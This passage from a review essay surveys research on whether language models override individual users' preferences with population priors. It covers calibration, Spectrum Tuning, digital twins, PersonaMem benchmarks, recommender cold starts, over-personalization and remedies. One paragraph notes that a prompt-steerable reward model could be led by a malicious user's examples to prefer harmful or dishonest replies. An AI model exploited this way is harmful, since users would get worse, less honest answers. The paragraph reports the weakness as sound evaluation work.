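|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 42.1% | 40.4% | 1.50 | 4.10 |
| Qwen3 14B | 41.1% | 40.6% | 1.74 | 4.35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.6% | 39.4% | 1.57 | 1.76 |

Accuracy depends only on which answer the model ranks first. Loss depends on how much probability it gave to the answer the person actually chose:

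loss = −ln(probability of the person's answer)

A loss of 1.50 corresponds to a probability of about 22 percent, and a loss of 4.10 to less than 2 percent. Gemma ranked the right answer first almost as often as before, but when it was wrong, it had usually given the person's actual answer a probability close to zero. Its calibration error, the average gap between its probabilities and how often it was right, rose from 1.5 to 22 percentage points. Qwen's rose from 2 to 19 points, and Llama's only from 1.2 to 2.4.

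This kind of overconfidence makes a model's priors more likely to override human judgments, even when its accuracy looks unchanged, because it takes more judgments to establish a preference to which the model had given almost no probability. A test that recorded only the model's first guess would not detect this overconfidence.

The loss doesn't show why the model is overconfident. Its prior may have become too narrow, or it may weigh the evidence sensibly and then exaggerate its conclusion. If it exaggerates, scaling down its stated probabilities would correct the problem without changing its first choice. The small changes in accuracy on this task fit exaggeration somewhat better, but it can't be the whole explanation, given the 35 drops in accuracy elsewhere.

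### Spectrum Tuning

Sorensen and colleagues also developed a replacement for the usual instruction training, called Spectrum Tuning. It trains a pretrained model on sequences that each come from one source, often one person. Each sequence opens with a task description, followed by questions and that source's answers in random order. The model predicts each answer in turn, and training adjusts its weights based only on how well it predicts the answers. The model sees each sequence once.

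Before the first answer, the model has only the description, so it does best by spreading its probability over the answers that people give. Each later answer adds evidence about this person, and the model does best by shifting its probabilities as far as that evidence warrants. Because the answers come in random order, the model also learns that their order carries no information. A fifth of the sequences omit the description, so the model has to work from the answers alone.

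Models trained with Spectrum Tuning were tested on tasks from sources not included in the training. On the World Values Survey, the loss fell to between 1.36 and 1.48, lower than the pretrained models' loss, and the calibration error was below 2 points for all three models. Across five multiple-choice tasks and three models, the loss was lower than the pretrained model's in 14 of 15 comparisons, while accuracy was better in 3, worse in 2 and about the same in the other 10. On a task about choosing flights, Llama's accuracy dropped from 42 to 33 percent. Spectrum Tuning thus restores the models' calibration but does little to help them infer what a person wants.

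Spectrum Tuning also works on models that have already had instruction training. Averaged over the models and multiple-choice tasks, instruction-trained models had 2.6 times the loss of the standard Spectrum-tuned ones. Applying Spectrum Tuning to the instruction-trained models reduced this to 1.08 times. The earlier training had evidently not destroyed what the models needed to make calibrated predictions.

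Data about people may not be essential to the gain. Sorensen and colleagues trained a version on ordinary knowledge and skill tasks in the same format, with a tenth as many sequences, and its multiple-choice loss was only 3 percent higher than the standard version's. A version trained on an equally small sample of Spectrum Suite did no better on this measure, although it gave more varied answers and matched the spread of opinion in groups more closely. Much of the gain seems to come from practice at predicting one answer after another. However, Spectrum-tuned models have roughly the same general abilities as pretrained models and usually do worse than instruction-trained ones on standard tests.

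### A competition to predict annotators

A competition called Learning With Disagreements, in which 15 teams submitted predictions, soon gave the method an outside test (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025, *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*). In one of its two tasks, systems had to predict how each annotator had labelled a text. The two larger datasets covered irony (506 annotators) and sarcasm (872 annotators).

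*Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (Sorensen and Choi, 2025) describes the competition's overall winner. Sorensen and Choi applied Spectrum Tuning to Gemma 3 12B, trained it further on each dataset's labels, and put as many of an annotator's earlier labels in the prompt as would fit. The prompt held an average of 16 labels for irony and 29 for sarcasm. They then removed these parts one at a time. For sarcasm, the table gives the average error as a share of the rating scale.

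| System | Irony, wrong labels | Sarcasm, average miss |
|---|---|---|
| The commonest label for everyone | 31.6% | 23.9% |
| Pretrained Gemma with the annotator's labels | 33.6% | 19.2% |
| Winning system | 28.9% | 15.6% |
| The same with one label per annotator | 30.5% | 18.5% |
| The same without training on the dataset | 31.6% | 19.1% |

On irony, pretrained Gemma with an annotator's labels in the prompt did worse than a rule that ignores both the annotator and the text. Even the winning system beat that rule by less than three points. The annotator's own labels helped, and cutting them to one made the system clearly worse on both datasets. But leaving out the training on the dataset hurt slightly more. Sorensen and Choi suggest that this training partly taught the model how the average annotator labels. If so, much of the improvement came from a default closer to the population prior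 rather than from giving the individual's judgments more weight.

Knowing an annotator's age, gender or nationality barely helped. Larger pretrained models generally did better, with the 27-billion-parameter Gemma ahead of the smaller ones on both irony and sarcasm. The pull experiments would suggest the opposite. Instruction training may partly explain the difference, since the two models with the strongest pull had it and these Gemma models did not.

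The other two datasets had only four annotators each, with hundreds of labels per person. On these, another team did better with a small, older model trained on pairs of a text and an annotator. On judging whether one sentence follows from another, that model had an error rate of 12 percent, compared with 27 percent for Sorensen and Choi's system. With that much data about each person, the model learned patterns that a prompt with about 30 examples did not convey.

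### People who disagree with others

Average competition scores do not show which annotators the systems predicted poorly. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, using 46 datasets and 15 algorithms. The algorithms were statistical predictors that learn from all annotators' ratings together, not language models with examples in a prompt. The researchers measured how often each annotator's ratings differed from others' ratings of the same text.

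The algorithms made larger errors for annotators who disagreed more with others. An increase of one standard deviation in disagreement added about 0.025 to the squared error when ratings are scaled from 0 to 1. On a scale from 0 to 100, this would raise a typical miss of 20 points to about 25. The number of ratings an annotator had given made no significant difference.

Part of this extra error may be unavoidable. Some people disagree with others because they follow an unusual rule, like the annotator with the authority habit. Others are tired or click at random, and no method could predict them well. Lowmanstone and colleagues' measure counts both kinds as disagreement. More ratings brought no benefit, perhaps because a few are enough, or because the algorithms rely so heavily on the crowd's ratings that further ratings from one person change little.

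Xu, Adams and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test on language models in *VISTA*. They gave an instruction-trained Llama 3 8B about 130 of a person's World Values Survey answers and had it predict that person's other answers. They compared this with their own method, which learns from thousands of other respondents how to condense a person's answers into 32 numbers, then uses those numbers to adjust the model's internal state.

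The learned profile was 2.6 percentage points more accurate than putting the person's answers in Llama's prompt. When Xu and colleagues gave each method a different person's answers instead, accuracy fell by about the same amount for both. Llama therefore made about as much use of the person's own answers as the learned method did, and its disadvantage must come mostly from its priors about people in general. Consistent with this, the two methods were almost equally accurate on questions that divide the population, so the learned profile won mainly on questions where most people agree.

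Xu and colleagues also separated the answers in which a person took the minority side from those in which they took the majority side. Across both kinds, putting the person's answers in the prompt had a net gain of −3.5, so it did more harm than good. Overriding a person's answers is evidently not the only danger, since a model may also read too much into them and attribute unusual opinions to someone who agrees with nearly everybody on that question.

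### Digital twins

In survey research, a digital twin is a language model that receives records about one person and answers new questions in that person's place. Some twins receive hundreds of the person's answers, so they should have an advantage over an assistant that has seen three bookings.

Most of the digital twins' accuracy came from predicting what people with the same demographics tend to say. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) cites an accuracy of 71.7 percent for twins built from more than 500 answers per person. People who answer the same questions twice agree with themselves only about 82 percent of the time, so the twins reached nearly 88 percent of that rate. But *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports that twins of the same respondents scored 0.765 with only demographic facts and 0.757 with 500 of the person's own answers.

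*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), a large pre-registered study, likewise found that twins were only minimally better than the same model without any information about the person. According to *Answering the persona, not the person*, the answers of twins and their humans in the published mega-study had an average correlation of just 0.20. In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), language models reproduced the overall distribution of survey answers reasonably well, but they predicted individual people's answers no better than simple statistical baselines, and usually worse.

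These results do not prove that the models ignored the 500 answers. Someone's views on religion may reveal little about how they would respond to an advertisement, in which case a correct reasoner would also stay with the default. The type of information matters too. *Answering the persona, not the person* cites earlier work in which two-hour interviews produced better predictions than demographics. A comparison with a good statistical method given the same answers would settle the matter. Xu and colleagues provide one for the World Values Survey, where their statistical predictor was 8.7 points more accurate with a person's own answers than with somebody else's, so in that survey a person's earlier answers contain a good deal of information about the later ones.

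Researchers often criticise digital twins, language models that answer as specific people, for being too similar to one another. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), 31 models answered a question about disliking change on behalf of 30 people. The people's own answers had a standard deviation of 0.83. For 29 of the models, the average answers for each person had a smaller standard deviation across the 30 people. The mean standard deviation across all 31 models was 0.55.

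Even the best possible predictions shrink towards the average, so less variation is not a fault in itself. If predictions have a correlation r with people's real answers, their standard deviation should be r times that of the answers. A standard deviation of 0.55 would be right for a correlation of about 0.66. If the correlation were nearer the 0.20 from the mega-study, which used other questions, the right standard deviation would be 0.17, and the twins would differ from one another too much.

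The variation in the models' answers also seems to have come from the wrong source. The answers followed one line in each person's profile, about how relevant the changes were to that person, and the models treated finding the changes irrelevant as a sign of disliking change. One model answered 2 in 552 of 560 attempts, although only 13 of the 30 people had chosen it. Like instruction-trained Gemma, it put almost all its probability on a sensible first guess.

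In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave four models a person's Facebook posts and had them fill in a 60-item personality questionnaire as that person. The models made better predictions for people with middling scores. For people with very high or very low scores, they often stayed close to central values, or did well at one end of the scale and badly at the other. Giving the models posts did not consistently improve their answers, and adding more posts did not reliably reduce the error.

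Posts are weaker evidence than a person's own answers to similar questions, so a careful reasoner would also stay fairly close to the middle. When Di Cursi and colleagues gave the models the person's actual personality scores instead of the posts, GPT-4 could fill in the questionnaire to match, most clearly for extraversion and neuroticism. For those traits, it could portray an unusual person when given the scores, but it could not reliably infer the scores from what the person had written.

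## Tests with simulated users and recommender systems

When a model fails to infer someone's personality from their Facebook posts, the posts may not contain enough evidence. Simulated users remove this doubt because the researcher decides what a user wants, includes clues in the user's messages and checks whether a model infers the preference from them. The simulated travellers in the flight study only chose flights, whereas newer simulated users chat with an assistant, ask it to improve their emails and mention their preferences in passing.

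### Preferences hidden in chat histories

For PersonaMem-v2, Jiang and colleagues had GPT-5 expand short descriptions of people into 1,000 detailed personas and write more than 20,000 preferences for them. GPT-5 then turned each preference into a conversation of two to six turns about something else, such as a translation or a message to a friend. A user's conversations totaled 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). A longer version added unrelated mathematics and programming to reach 128,000.

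Each persona has some stereotypical, neutral and anti-stereotypical preferences. An anti-stereotypical preference might be a retired soldier's love of ballet. The stereotypical and anti-stereotypical labels are based on GPT-5's predictions of who would hold each preference.

At the end of the history, the user asks a question, and the tested model chooses among four answers. All four are reasonable, but only one suits this user. GPT-5 discarded any question that a model could answer without the history and any for which a second answer also suited the user. About 30 percent of the questions passed all the checks.

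Jiang and colleagues tested six OpenAI models. Blind guessing would be right 25 percent of the time, so the last column of the table estimates how often the models answered correctly without guessing, assuming that all their other answers were blind guesses.

| Type of preference | Correct answers | Answers known |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypical | 48.9% | 32% |
| Neutral | 41.6% | 22% |
| Anti-stereotypical | 33.0% | 11% |

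Removing the unrelated material made no significant difference, so the models probably struggled mainly to interpret the clues rather than to find them. Jiang and colleagues take the gap between the types as a sign that models rely on "population priors" instead of the individual's behaviour.

### Other explanations for the gap

A correct Bayesian would also show some gap. A user's other conversations reveal details such as their job and background. If a preference is stereotypical, these details suggest the same answer as the clue, so a model that misses the clue can still choose correctly. If the preference is anti-stereotypical, they suggest a wrong answer. The models did about 7 points better on stereotypical preferences than on neutral ones and about 9 points worse on anti-stereotypical ones, which fits this account.

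The expected size of the gap depends on how clear the clues are, which Jiang and colleagues did not measure separately for each type. GPT-5 may have written vaguer clues for preferences that suited a persona badly, or those clues may have stood out because they were odd. The wrong answers may also have differed. For the soldier who loves ballet, a model would be especially likely to pick a wrong answer that suits a typical soldier. One check would be to show the models only the conversation that contains the clue, since any gap that remained could hardly come from what the rest of the history reveals about the user.

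The phrase "population priors" also overstates the evidence, because labels based on GPT-5's guesses identify atypical preferences, which are not necessarily minority ones. All six models also came from the company that made GPT-5, so they may share its priors. Models from other companies might rate different people's preferences as unlikely.

Some of the failures were avoidable. Jiang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 18,000 similar questions about other personas, and it answered 53.8 percent correctly, compared with 45.6 percent for GPT-5-Chat. The histories evidently contained clues that GPT-5-Chat had not used, although the smaller model may also have learned how GPT-5 tends to phrase its hints and correct answers.

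### A version based on real behaviour

The follow-up, *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), reports results for 27 tasks, none of which compares stereotypical with anti-stereotypical preferences, so the evidence for the gap still comes from the 2025 test.

The new version meets two objections to the old one. Its preferences come from more than a million recorded likes, saves, skips and other reactions to social media posts, and it tests models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The best system scored 53.7 percent overall. The 200 users are still partly artificial, because each is drawn from the pooled records of about ten real people with similar interests. GPT-5.5 inferred the preferences from these records and supplied the names, careers and writing styles.

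The most relevant result is that GPT-5.5 often relied on preferences that had expired, such as an interest in cruises after the cruise was over. It did so in 51.4 percent of its answers when it used Mem0, a commercial memory system that stores short facts and retrieves the ones closest to the question. When it instead kept a page of notes that it revised as new activity came in, it did so in 25.7 percent. A stored preference is part of an assistant's prior, so in these cases the assistant kept relying on its prior after the evidence for it was out of date.

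When a test uses real behaviour, a low score doesn't show that a model overrode the user's preferences, because nobody knows how predictable a person's next click is. Simulation was supposed to remove this doubt. In one task based on real behaviour, a system ranks 16 posts, one of which the user went on to like or otherwise engage with. The systems scored between 25 and 35 out of 100, while a random order would score about 18.

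### Starting a recommender from a model's guesses

A new recommender has no data about its users, so a developer might start it with a language model's guesses about what people choose. Bayley, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Jump Start or False Start?*, tested this with three conjoint surveys, in which people choose between invented options whose features vary at random so researchers can estimate how much each feature matters. In one survey, 1,970 Americans each made five choices between two hypothetical COVID-19 vaccines that differed in features such as effectiveness, side effects and country of origin. In the other two, people chose which of two immigrants to admit or which of three American destinations to visit.

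The recommender uses a respondent's age, income and similar details to recommend one of the options, then records whether the respondent chose it. From this it estimates how much each feature matters to different kinds of people. To give the recommender a head start, a language model played invented respondents and made as many as 10,000 choices, which the recommender treated as real. Bayley and colleagues then reversed some of these choices to see how much error the method could tolerate. The table shows how many fewer mistakes the recommender made on the vaccine survey when it started with GPT-4o's choices than when it started with none.

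| Choices reversed | 1,000 invented choices | 10,000 invented choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% fewer | 11.5% fewer |
| 30% | 4.2% fewer | 7.5% fewer |
| 40% | 2.2% fewer | 3.0% fewer |
| 50% | 3.9% more | 7.8% more |
| 70% | 7.9% more | 32.4% more |

The head start persisted when 30 percent of the choices were reversed, nearly disappeared at 40 percent and became a disadvantage from 50 percent on. This is because reversing a share p of the choices multiplies the apparent strength of every preference by 1 − 2p. At 30 percent, preferences look 40 percent as strong but still point the right way. At 50 percent, the choices are random, and the recommender starts with a high-confidence estimate that no feature matters. Above 50 percent, its initial estimates are the opposite of the language model's guesses.

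The number of invented choices sets the weight of the prior. With 10,000 invented choices, the default counts about as much as all 9,850 real choices in the survey. A larger weight increases both the benefit of good guesses and the harm from bad ones.

Bayley and colleagues also replaced some choices with random ones and found that this never did worse than starting from nothing, even when they replaced 70 percent of them. They describe random errors as much milder than reversals. But with two options, half of the random replacements match the original choice, so replacing 70 percent at random changes only 35 percent, and reversing 35 percent did no harm either.

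The 30 percent tolerance comes mainly from the vaccine survey. On immigration, even unaltered guesses reduced mistakes by less than 2 percent, and reversing 30 percent of them often made the recommender perform worse than it did with no head start. On travel, the Qwen 3 model's unaltered guesses increased mistakes by 1.4 to 2.5 percent, which Bayley and colleagues attribute to guesses that were systematically wrong about what people want. The increase was small, though, and with 10,000 invented choices its margin of error included zero.

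### One number for a bad prior

Bayley and colleagues show that the effect of the head start depends mainly on a single quantity, the prior error:

B₀ = √((θ₀ − θ*)ᵀ A₀ (θ₀ − θ*))

Here θ₀ is the list of weights that the recommender learns from the language model's choices, one for each feature, and θ* is the list that describes real people. A₀ records how much the invented choices reveal about each feature. With a single feature, the formula comes to roughly

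B₀ ≈ |guessed weight − true weight| × √(number of invented choices)

If the default guess is off by 0.1, the prior error is 1 with 100 invented choices and 10 with 10,000. The prior error therefore depends on both how far the guess is from the truth and how much weight the recommender gives it. Bayley and colleagues proved that after any number of real choices, the recommender's error exceeds the usual limit on random error by at most B₀.

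In all three surveys, the language models with smaller prior errors gave more useful head starts. On vaccines, the prior error ranged from 44.4 for GPT-4o to 62.3 for Qwen 3. Calculating the prior error requires real people's choices, so a developer without any such data cannot use it. Bayley and colleagues did not calculate it for starting from nothing, so it ranks the language models without showing whether any of them would help.

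A comparison of a language model's default with the population prior can also go out of date. Guesses from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo about nine months older gave consistently larger benefits than the newer version's. The score sums errors across all respondents, so it does not show whether the guesses helped or harmed people with rare preferences.

### Using a preference where it doesn't belong

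Giving a person's preferences more weight can lead a model to apply them where they don't belong, which is called over-personalization. For example, someone who likes jokes may not want one in a letter to the tax office. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (Jang, Jun and Lee, 2026) examines how this happens in open models.

When Jang and colleagues asked only whether a stored preference should influence a reply, the models usually judged well. In one set of tests, Gemma 4 31B correctly rejected 99 percent of the preferences that shouldn't influence the reply. But when it wrote the replies, it used those preferences anyway. A judging model rated how strongly the replies reflected them, and the average was 9.4 on a scale from 1 to 10.

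To find the cause, Jang and colleagues measured the odds a model gave to applying a preference. Telling the model it would also have to write a personalized reply raised these odds, whether or not the preference was appropriate. In Ministral 3 8B, they rose about twentyfold on the same set of tests. Telling it to write a fixed phrase afterwards had almost no effect.

In Bayesian terms, this resembles a change in the prior odds. It pushes every decision towards "apply", but the model still distinguishes suitable preferences from unsuitable ones about as well as before. Correcting the odds by a constant factor raised Ministral's correct rejections from 15 to 71 percent. Letting another model reason for longer made almost no difference.

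A subtler problem is preference narrowing, in which an assistant given information about a user stops offering options that the user would find useful. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, gave models 100 requests for advice on behalf of 50 personas. They pooled the answers into about 20 options per request and identified the ones that would be useful to each persona. GPT-5.4 mentioned 87.4 percent of the useful options without a user profile and 34.2 percent with one. All 13 models tested mentioned fewer useful options when given a profile, between 34 and 53 percent.

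The models' omissions varied with the user's gender, age and health, and they amplified social stereotypes. This is more worrying than the shorter length of the lists, which is not necessarily a problem, since few people who ask for advice want twenty suggestions. A model might, for example, stop suggesting hikes to someone whose profile mentions an illness, even if that person would enjoy them. In that case, the model uses one fact to assign the person to a type and infers everything else from that type. The same stereotypes that make anti-stereotypical preferences hard to infer can therefore also narrow a model's suggestions.

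### Ignoring three bookings and overusing one sentence

The same models can make both kinds of error. On PersonaMem-v2 questions that required distinguishing the user's preferences from those in other people's messages, the six models answered correctly only 17.5 percent of the time. This is below the 25 percent expected from guessing, which suggests that they often attributed the other person's preference to the user, though results varied widely.

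An assistant has to work out what the user wants and then decide whether it matters for the present request. Weak evidence mainly makes the first step harder. In the example with two types of traveller, three expensive bookings raise the probability of type B from 5 to 50 percent. Suppose instead that the traveller writes "I don't mind paying more for a good flight", and that type-B travellers are 100 times as likely to write this as other travellers. The sentence alone would raise the probability from 5 to 84 percent, so a correct reasoner should give it more weight than the three bookings.

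The sentence is still only about flights and doesn't show whether the traveller also wants an expensive tent. The results of Jang and colleagues suggest that models, when writing a reply, tend to misjudge whether a preference applies to something else. An assistant could therefore overlook three expensive bookings, yet mention a stated taste for comfort when the user asks about bus times.

An explicitly stated preference can change a model's answer even when the question calls for a neutral one. Wang and colleagues reversed a preference in users' profiles and asked such questions. The model's reply switched to the opposite side in 94.8 percent of cases.

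Making a model give more weight to all its information about a user would probably reduce the first kind of error but increase the second. PersonaMem-v3 gives some evidence of this trade-off, which Jiang and colleagues call the "over-personalization tax", but the effect varies by model. When the models worked from their own notes instead of the full history, GPT-5.5's score for holding back when it should fell from 75.4 to 71.0 percent, while Gemini 3.5 Flash's rose from 57.0 to 69.9 percent.

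Wang and colleagues asked models to consider first whether they needed the personal information. Claude Haiku 4.5's score for leaving out irrelevant personal details rose from 15.6 to 91.0 percent, but the share of useful options it mentioned rose only from 30.6 to 38.9 percent. It is apparently easier to stop a model from mentioning a profile than to stop the profile from narrowing the model's advice.

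### What simulated users leave out

With simulated users, a researcher knows the true preferences and controls how rare they are. The researcher can also change one thing at a time, including a user's background, which can't be changed for real users. For example, the researcher could put the same email about ballet in the histories of a retired soldier and a dance teacher. If a model then inferred a love of ballet more often for the teacher, the difference would have to come from its priors about the two people.

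But when a model simulates an unusual user, it relies on its own assumptions about how such a person talks. Real people with a minority preference may use words from their own community or keep the preference to themselves. Others may have learned to state it bluntly because people often misunderstand them. If GPT-5's characters lack these habits, a test that uses those characters cannot show how well models understand the real people.

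Records of real behaviour only partly solve this. Blending several people's records dilutes whatever is peculiar to one of them. PersonaMem-v3 also keeps a lasting preference only if the supporting evidence totals at least 20 points. An explicit action such as a like counts for one point, and an indirect sign such as lingering on a post counts for half a point, so the test leaves out a lasting taste that someone revealed only through three likes. Because GPT-5.5 worked without demographic data, the test also cannot show which real groups hold which preferences.

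The conjoint surveys record real people's choices, but only between options that the researchers described. Someone whose decision depended on a vaccine's ingredients could not show this in their answers.

The 33 percent accuracy in PersonaMem-v2 could overestimate or underestimate how accurate models would be with real people who have atypical preferences. Real people's hints may be harder for a model to interpret than the ones GPT-5 wrote, or they may say what they want more plainly than GPT-5's characters do.

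## Attempts to give a person's judgments more weight

If an assistant overrides its users' judgments, its developer can try to change the model's prior, how it updates, or how it turns beliefs into answers. Each change addresses a different cause, so finding out which one works helps show why the override occurred.

### Telling a model to ignore its prior

The easiest remedy is to add an instruction to the prompt. In *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) added "do not rely on your prior knowledge" to prompts that asked the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to count a row of identical letters, form an acronym, or decode a message in which each letter stood for its neighbour in the alphabet. The model was much better at all three tasks when the right answer was a common word or number. In one message, for example, it decoded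 every letter of "infidel" correctly and then wrote "infield".

The researchers also retrained the model on a few thousand examples, adjusting either all 32 layers or only one. None of the test answers appeared in the training examples, so the model could not have memorized them.

| Version of Llama 3 | Counting | Cipher | Acronyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 11.5% | 31.9% | 12.8% |
| With the added sentence | 49.2% | 34.5% | 46.3% |
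| All layers retrained | 37.5% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| Best single layer retrained | 72.3% | 99.4% | 99.9% |

The added sentence contains no information about the puzzles, so its effect on counting and acronyms is good evidence that the model could already work out many of the answers but its prior led it away from them. The improvement from retraining is weaker evidence, because retraining can also teach a skill. But retraining helped less with tasks such as multiplying three-digit numbers, where every possible answer is rare and the prior barely favours one over another. After retraining, the model's counting accuracy fell as the rows got longer, without the earlier jumps at multiples of ten.

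Two methods meant to weaken the prior by adjusting a model's internal state along a single direction did not work. On acronyms, the adjusted models scored 3.9 and 6.7 percent, worse than the original model.

Each of these puzzles has one right answer that can be worked out from the prompt alone. Three bookings do not establish what a traveller will want next, so a reasoner still needs some prior. The closest it can come to ignoring its prior is to treat all preferences as equally common, which helped type-B travellers in the earlier example but did more harm to everyone else. The sentence might help a model that has already inferred what the traveller wants but still recommends low fares by default, though Zhang and colleagues did not test it on preferences.

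### Training a model on many people

Another approach is to train a model on many people's judgments, so that it learns how far a few of them should move its predictions. Training on a Bayesian assistant's guesses does this, and so does Spectrum Tuning. An earlier method comes from Zhao, Dang and Grover (2024), in *Group Preference Optimization*, who attached a small separate network to a language model and trained it on survey answers from different groups. The training repeats five steps:

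1. Pick a group at random, such as American college graduates.
2. Pick a random number of the group's answers to serve as examples.
3. Hide the group's other answers.
4. Have the network predict the hidden answers from the examples.
5. Adjust the network's weights so that the true answers become more probable, then start again with another group.

The network has to learn how strong its prior should be, because the number of examples varies. With one example, it predicts best by staying close to what the training groups generally say, and with many, by following the record of the group it is predicting. Ideally, its predictions match those of a Bayesian whose prior is the spread of opinion among the training groups. The network has no information about the order of the examples, so it cannot favour recent ones as the models in the coin experiments did.

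Zhao and colleagues tested the network on groups it had not been trained on, giving it 15 or 20 examples. Its predictions scored 7.1 percent higher than the next-best method's for American demographic groups and 8.4 percent higher for countries. Putting a group's answers in the language model's prompt instead made the model's predictions worse than giving it no examples, possibly because the format was unfamiliar. The network still made large mistakes. It estimated that 26 percent of Jewish Americans were very worried about climate change, when the survey figure was 48 percent, though its estimate for college graduates was almost exactly right.

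In *FSPO*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2026) applied the same kind of training to individuals and chatbot replies. Each example is a pair of replies with the user's choice between them, and the training changes the language model itself. Collecting enough real comparisons would have been difficult, so they used language models to invent 1,500 users and their preferences. They then tested the trained model on 50 real people, who each labelled some pairs and compared replies to 11 new questions. They preferred the personalized reply to the original model's 68 percent of the time.

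Some of that advantage may not come from personalization. In tests with the invented users, ordinary preference training, which ignores who the user is, beat the original model 72.4 percent of the time, compared with 82.6 percent for the personalized version. The study of real people did not include that comparison. It also did not include replies personalized for somebody else, which would have shown how much a person's own judgments contributed.

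The invented users' preferences were also unusually easy to learn. Singh and colleagues added details to each user's description until the user's choices were nearly predictable, and they regenerated data when users disagreed with one another too much. This gives the model clear patterns to learn, but it removes some of the users whom a default serves worst. It may also teach the model to give each judgment too much weight, since real people choose less consistently.

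### A reward model that can change its standard

A reward model normally applies the same standard to everyone until a developer retrains it. Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, built one that takes its standard from comparisons in the prompt. For each candidate reply, it produces a quality score u and a confidence score. The difference in quality between two replies gives the probability μ that the person prefers the first:

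μ = 1 / (1 + e^(u₂ − u₁))

The confidence scores add up to a weight, τ, which is equivalent to α + β in the averaging formula. A model's μ of 0.8 and τ of 5 carry the same weight as four judgments in favour of the first reply and one against.

Training rewards the model for giving a high probability to the reply people preferred, but penalizes it for moving away from a uniform prior, which treats every value of the probability as equally likely. The penalty shrinks as the number of examples, N, grows. At the strength used in the main tests, the best possible score on a single training pair comes at

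μ = (1 + 10N) / (2 + 10N)

This is the averaging formula with a prior weight of 2, where each example counts as ten judgments. Training therefore discourages probabilities above 92 percent after one example and above 97 percent after three.

Although this limit was loose, it made a large difference. Hong and colleagues reversed a share of the examples in the prompt and measured the share of new pairs on which the model followed the reversed preference. With 32 examples, the two shares differed by an average of 25 percentage points without the penalty and 10 with it. Pulling the model towards a uniform prior thus made it follow mixed judgments more closely, perhaps because it kept a few examples from making the model nearly certain.

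However, this measure doesn't quite capture what a good assistant should do. As with the biased coin, the model's probabilities should match the mixture, but it doesn't have to choose in the same proportions.

When all the examples favoured the more harmful or dishonest reply, the model chose that kind of reply in up to 89 percent of new pairs. That is impressive for a reversed-label control, but it also means that a malicious user or a batch of mistaken labels could make the model prefer worse replies.

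Flexibility can also reduce accuracy for people with ordinary preferences. On a standard test of reward models, the method's accuracy rose from 60.5 percent with one example to 65.7 percent with four and 70.8 percent with 64, while a conventional reward model scored 70.2 percent with none. The examples also illustrated shared standards, such as safety or correct mathematics, so the results do not measure how well the method learns one person's taste.

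### People unlike the training population

A model trained on many people acquires a prior that suits those people. In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) tested how well such a model predicts the choices of people unlike those it was trained on. They drew simulated people's preferences from two clusters and trained GPT-2, a small model, to predict their choices from examples. Its accuracy was 92.5 percent for new people from those two clusters and 69.4 percent for people from a third.

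They proved that, in a simplified model, some of this error can remain even with unlimited examples. The model averages a person's choices and converts the average into a prediction using a fixed formula learned in training. The formula suits the training population but distorts the preferences of some other people. An override with this cause would remain no matter how many flights the traveller booked.

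The obstacle is the model's fixed formula. Sun and colleagues instead blame the choices themselves, but they go too far in saying that choices show the direction of a preference and not its strength. In their setup, people are more likely to choose the option they prefer when they strongly prefer it, so the frequency of each choice does show strength. Hong and colleagues cite the standard result that ordinary statistical fitting recovers people's true preferences from enough comparisons of this kind.

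One proposed remedy is to record how long each choice took, since people tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. Adding response times raised accuracy for the third cluster to 87.5 percent and slightly lowered it for the training clusters, to 90.5 percent.

The study also used data from 42 real people who chose between pairs of foods. For people outside the training group, response times raised accuracy from 63.1 to 70.5 percent when the model had sixteen choices to learn from, but only from 58.1 to 60.5 percent when it had four. Response times would probably help little with three bookings. They are also easy to misread, because a traveller who stops to answer the phone looks undecided. The theory averages the times of several people with identical preferences, which an assistant serving one traveller cannot do.

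### Keeping the arithmetic outside the model

In all these methods, a neural network still combines the judgments. In *Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences*, Gan, Tang and Liu (2026) used a small conventional program instead. They simulated users who ask an agent for help with tasks such as finding a flight or a share price. Six tools can do each type of task, and each user has favourites that the agent has to discover. After every request, the agent learns whether it chose the tool the user wanted.

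The program estimates how likely each tool is to succeed with that user, and adds a bonus for tools it has rarely tried. In one version of the agent, the program chooses the tool, and the language model intervenes only if the user has named a tool. In the other, the program's estimates go into the prompt as percentages, and the language model chooses the tool.

The researchers compared the versions by regret, which here means the number of requests out of 500 where the agent chose a tool the user did not want.

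| Language model | Estimates in the prompt | Estimates decide |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 369.6 | 264.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 309.6 | 255.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 327.1 | 256.8 |

Some regret is unavoidable because the users did not always want the same tool. The regret was about 376 without any information about the user, so putting the estimates in Qwen's prompt barely helped.

To find out why, Gan and colleagues recorded how often Qwen departed from the program's first choice when the user had not named a tool. It did so on 61 to 87 percent of requests, depending on whether the prompt gave percentages, raw counts or verbal descriptions, and on how firmly the prompt told Qwen to follow them. Qwen was right 41 to 46 percent of the time when it followed the program and 12 to 17 percent when it did not. When the prompt instructed Qwen to pick the top-ranked tool with "no exceptions", it still picked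 a different one on 69 percent of requests, and it became worse at using a tool the user had asked for by name.

Like Gemma in the flight study, Qwen failed to turn a stated belief into a decision. It did not have to infer anything here, so neither a lack of evidence nor weak updating can explain these choices. But the difference in regret probably exaggerates this failure. The program learns only about tools the agent has tried, so an agent that chooses badly also ends up with poorer estimates. The agents also had to reply with only a tool's name, which left little room for reasoning. In a version where the prompt listed each tool's past successes, adding worked examples, a clear rule and a ranking step reduced Qwen's regret from 339 to 312.

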